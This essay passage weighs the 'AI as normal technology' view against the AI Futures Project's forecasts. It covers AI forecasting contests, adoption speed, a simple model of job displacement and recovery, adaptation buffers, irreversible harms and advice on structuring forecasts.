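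Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such tests, arguing in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam mainly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. This criticism is fair for exams but applies less to the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that clients had paid for. The best score on that index has also risen quickly.

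They also doubt that AI can go far beyond human ability at many real tasks. They argue that some events are so unpredictable that trained people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that an observer in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and one in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters.

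Forecasting contests in 2026 came close to testing this. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But in a comparison between teams, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

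The professionals' lead over the bots grew from 8.9 points in late 2024 to 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so anyone extrapolating in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind. By spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close, though he also works with a company that builds forecasting AI.

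In a second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance. *The copier line* adds that none of the 527 entrants on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price supplied with the question.

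Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. They would expect parity if people were already near the limit, but the AI Futures Project would also expect it shortly before AI pulled ahead. Results from the next year or two should be more informative. The questions also match the prediction imperfectly, since many are not geopolitical. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares.

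### Whether adoption stays slow

If AI won at forecasting, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

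Safety is one reason to adopt AI slowly. A tool built by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already spotted the problem. Errors like this take time to find, and hospitals have good reason to wait until they are found.

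The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither measured the share of medical work that AI does.

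The same gap appears across the economy. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Anyone who took the first figure for U would have overstated adoption at work by a factor of at least 11. But even people known for expecting fast adoption can underestimate how much customers will pay. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

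AI 2027 is also less extreme about ordinary employers than its reputation suggests. In the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI takes some jobs and creates others in late 2026, and the US Department of Defense integrates it slowly because of procurement rules. The rapid progress comes from a fictional AI company that uses its own models to do AI research. These models make its progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI in early 2026, and three times as fast by January 2027. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms. If the other half, from extra computing power, continued at its old rate, overall progress would be 1.25 times as fast in early 2026 and twice as fast by January 2027.

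AI companies face few of the obstacles that hospitals do. They have little regulation to comply with, know the technology well and can use a new model the day it is ready. They could therefore adopt AI quickly for years while nearly everyone else adopts it slowly. The two sides disagree most about whether AI would then help remove the remaining obstacles. The AI Futures Project expects research by AI to produce systems capable enough to do so, even where the obstacle is red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system, although they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

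The speed of AI adoption depends largely on whether companies have to reorganise before they can use it. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around them, which helps explain why the gains took nearly 40 years to appear. An AI agent could in principle join a company as a new employee does, using the same email, documents and software. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could fit into existing jobs in this way, whereas earlier technologies required jobs to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's best counterargument is that much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down. But new employees don't have that knowledge either, and most pick it up within months. If agents could do the same, this obstacle would delay the gains from AI much less than the need to redesign factories delayed the gains from electricity.

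Companies reluctant to adopt AI may not control how quickly it spreads. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups and lightly regulated countries could adopt AI first and take business from everyone else, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Adoption would then rise even if established firms did not reorganise. Newcomers would find this harder in hospitals and courts, where they too need a licence.

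Slow adoption is still the best default assumption for medicine, law and heavy industry, where regulation and physical equipment matter most. It is a much weaker assumption for work done entirely on a computer. Home working barely grew for 25 years and then jumped within weeks, so slow adoption in computer-based work so far doesn't mean it will stay slow.

### The remaining tasks and the new ones

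People have often kept their jobs because machines could do only part of them. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers. As long as a person has to do those things, a self-driving truck replaces only part of a driver's work. But this protection lasts only while AI can't do the other tasks.

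In the simplified model of software work, writing 2.8 times as much code with the same human effort in reviewing and releasing it raised output to only 1.24 times its earlier level, so a company needed 81 per cent of its staff to produce as much as before. If AI also multiplied the reviewing and releasing effort by 2.8, output would rise to 2.8 times its earlier level and the company would need 36 per cent of its staff. The direct effect (X) would more than triple without any further improvement in writing code.

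Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift toward specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think market forces will encourage this, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. That is plausible while mistakes are common, but as they become rarer, a supervisor finds fewer for the same salary, and the case for keeping one depends more on law, liability and the cost of the worst errors.

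New tasks have also traditionally protected workers, because machines usually couldn't do them. But an AI that can learn most computer work might learn a new task as quickly as a person could, and then the task would add to output without employing anybody. People might still keep some jobs through comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon expected, but those jobs wouldn't necessarily pay well. If an AI that costs 50 cents an hour to run does as much as a person, few employers will pay a person much more than 50 cents an hour for the same work.

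Reinstatement may continue in work where customers want a human being, the law requires one, or the job needs manual skills that robots don't yet have. The number of such jobs and the number of displaced people who can do them both matter. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators took jobs in offices and restaurants. If AI reduced office work across many industries at once, the next generation would have fewer alternatives.

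### Why speed matters

Adaptation takes time, so the same shock does more harm when it comes quickly. Suppose that a technology displaces a share S of workers at an even pace over T years, and that displaced workers recover at a rate r, meaning they find comparable work. The number still displaced, D, grows by S/T a year and shrinks by r × D. It peaks at the end of the T years, at

peak = (S/T)/r × (1 − e^(−rT))

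The table gives the peak when the technology displaces 20 per cent of workers in total. The numbers are only illustrative. A recovery rate of 0.5 means about 39 per cent of people who lost their jobs on the same day would recover within a year.

| Length of the shock, T | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| 5 years | 4.0% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
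| 2 years | 8.6% | 12.6% | 15.7% |

With r at 0.5, a shock spread over 20 years leaves at most 2 per cent of workers displaced at any one time, while a shock spread over two years leaves up to 12.6 per cent displaced. In the American labour force of about 170 million, those peaks are 3.4 million and 21 million people. A forecaster who correctly predicted how many jobs would be lost and how fast workers would recover could still overestimate the peak by a factor of six by expecting adoption to take two years when it took 20.

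The table also shows that the recovery rate affects the peak less when the shock is faster. Halving the recovery rate doubles the peak in a 20-year shock but raises it by only about a quarter in a two-year shock, because in the shorter one most people lose their jobs before many have had time to recover. Forecasters of a very fast shock should therefore worry most about its size and date, though the recovery rate still determines how long the harm lasts.

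In this model the average displaced worker spends 1/r years without comparable work, or two years when r is 0.5, regardless of T. A fast shock concentrates the same total loss into a shorter period. But in practice it would probably increase the total too, because r is unlikely to stay constant. Millions of people looking for work at once compete for the same vacancies, and they spend less, which puts other people out of work. On the other hand, governments may do far more in response to 12 per cent than to 2 per cent.

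A slow shock can still do harm if recovery is slow enough. About half of the older telephone operators displaced by dialling were still out of work up to ten years later, which implies an annual recovery rate, r, of roughly 0.07. At that rate, displacement would peak at almost 11 per cent of workers even if the shock were spread over 20 years. The figure for r comes from one group of women a century ago, some of whom may not have wanted another job, so it is better treated as a warning that recovery can be slow than as an estimate of r.

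### Buying time to adapt

Preparation can reduce the shock. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. The first AI system to reach a given level is expensive, and usually only a few companies can build one. Costs then fall and others catch up. Toner argues that governments can't stop this spread for long, so they should use the interval to build defences.

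Ordinary users now have less time to learn about a technology before it reaches them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet, because computers were expensive and early connections were slow. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of users the day a company releases it, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this has made deep adoption much faster.

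Bernardi and colleagues propose that societies use whatever time there is to repeatedly identify risks, develop responses and put them into practice. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. They consider adaptation more urgent as the number of AI developers grows, because it becomes harder to control which systems exist and who has them.

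In 2026, AI companies delayed or restricted some of their strongest models, which were very good at finding security flaws in software, while defenders used similar tools to find and patch those flaws first. If defenders could repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, a six-month delay would leave a quarter of them for attackers. Without any repairs, the same delay would only postpone the attacks. The value of a delay therefore depends on the repair rate, r, at least as much as on its length. The drawbacks are that delays withhold useful tools and give the few organisations with early access an advantage over everyone else.

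This resembles the work on the year 2000 bug, but without a fixed deadline. Defenders in 2026 had to guess how long it would take a less careful company, or a foreign government, to build an equally capable model. As with the year 2000 bug, if few attacks follow, people will disagree for years about whether the patches prevented them.

Many warnings about AI leave out such responses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two scenarios in which AI harms society gradually. In one, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In the other, smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička's main criticism is that the feedback in both scenarios only makes things worse. Neither allows for organised opposition or for people changing their minds about AI as the damage becomes visible, so both in effect set adaptation (A) close to zero.

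That is a real omission, and the 1964 memorandum and the warnings about the year 2000 bug partly shared it. But Jedlička doesn't claim that the reaction would always help. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise cause sudden social upheaval before the technology itself had done much, which would make A negative.

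The critique also leaves open how large and how fast the response would be, which a forecaster needs to know. Strikes work because employers need workers, and governments listen partly because they need taxpayers. If AI reduced that dependence before most people objected, people would have less power to respond when they tried. The response is most likely to work if it starts early, when the harm is least obvious.

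### Harms that nobody can reverse

All of this assumes that people can recover. In the model, as r approaches zero, the peak approaches S, no matter how long the shock takes. Spreading an irreversible harm over 20 years doesn't reduce it unless people use the time to prevent some of it.

People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes with it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits on trading. The crash was expensive, but markets survived it and the next one was less dangerous. Quiggin's advice to fix most computer systems after they failed also depended on being able to recover from the failures. That method would not work for a disaster that killed most people or gave a small group permanent control over everyone else, because people could not correct the mistake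 afterwards.

Adaptation is one of the main things people disagree about in arguments over AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with each new danger, as they have before, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure allows no second chance. Their dispute is largely about adaptation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio have a similar disagreement over jobs. Both expect AI to eliminate some, but they differ on whether the labour market will correct itself without government help.

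A history of false alarms is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. If a catastrophe had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one would be 82 per cent over ten years and 36 per cent over 50.

The AI Futures Project makes a related point using an article by the economist Tyler Cowen, dated 3 March 2020. Cowen described one group that extrapolated the growth of Covid-19 and another that expected it to fade because very bad outcomes are rare. The second group's reasoning is usually reliable, but it failed badly that month. Anyone who dismisses a warning about AI only because earlier warnings failed is reasoning the same way.

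A weak forecast doesn't become credible because the harm it predicts would be irreversible. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures against superintelligence could do serious damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A forecaster who claims there will be no second chance should therefore identify the step that people couldn't undo and explain why nobody would notice the danger before then. Most people can recover from losing a job, for instance, although someone of 60 may not.

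### Advice for forecasters

Forecasters can avoid many of the old mistakes by estimating the four factors separately. The table shows an invented forecast for customer-service jobs by December 2030.

| Factor | Forecast | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, K | 0.8 | Share of a sample of real enquiries that AI resolves correctly |
| Adoption, U | 0.5 | Share of those enquiries that companies give to AI |
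| Direct effect, X | 0.5 | Staff hours displaced for each hour of work that AI takes over |
| Adaptation, A | 0.6 | Share of displaced staff who have found comparable work |

The first three figures give an initial shock of 20 per cent, and adaptation reduces the realised impact to 8 per cent. None of these figures looks implausible, but if K, U, X and the 0.4 left after adaptation were each 1.5 times too high, the true impact would be 1.6 per cent, a fifth of the forecast. Four modest errors in the same direction are enough to produce a famously wrong forecast, and someone who published only the 8 per cent would never find out which of them to correct.

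Forecasts should use measures close to the outcome that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of happening by 2040. The question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, so even a correct forecast would reveal little about jobs.

A forecast should also state what response it assumes. For customer service, one version might assume no new policy and another that the government pays for retraining and tops up lower wages. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. They are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes about. But where states or countries choose different policies, a forecaster can make a prediction for each and check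 them all.

Finally, forecasts need dates, including a date by which the forecaster would admit to being wrong. AI 2027 gave enough dates for its authors to measure how far events had fallen behind the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor are less willing to give them. They say 2027 will look much like 2025, but they regard detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 as meaningful only to people who share the other side's assumptions, and they describe their own thesis as almost a tautology. They could make it easier to test without writing a scenario, by forecasting the share of office work that AI will do in 2030, with a range and a note of how much reorganisation companies will have had to do first.
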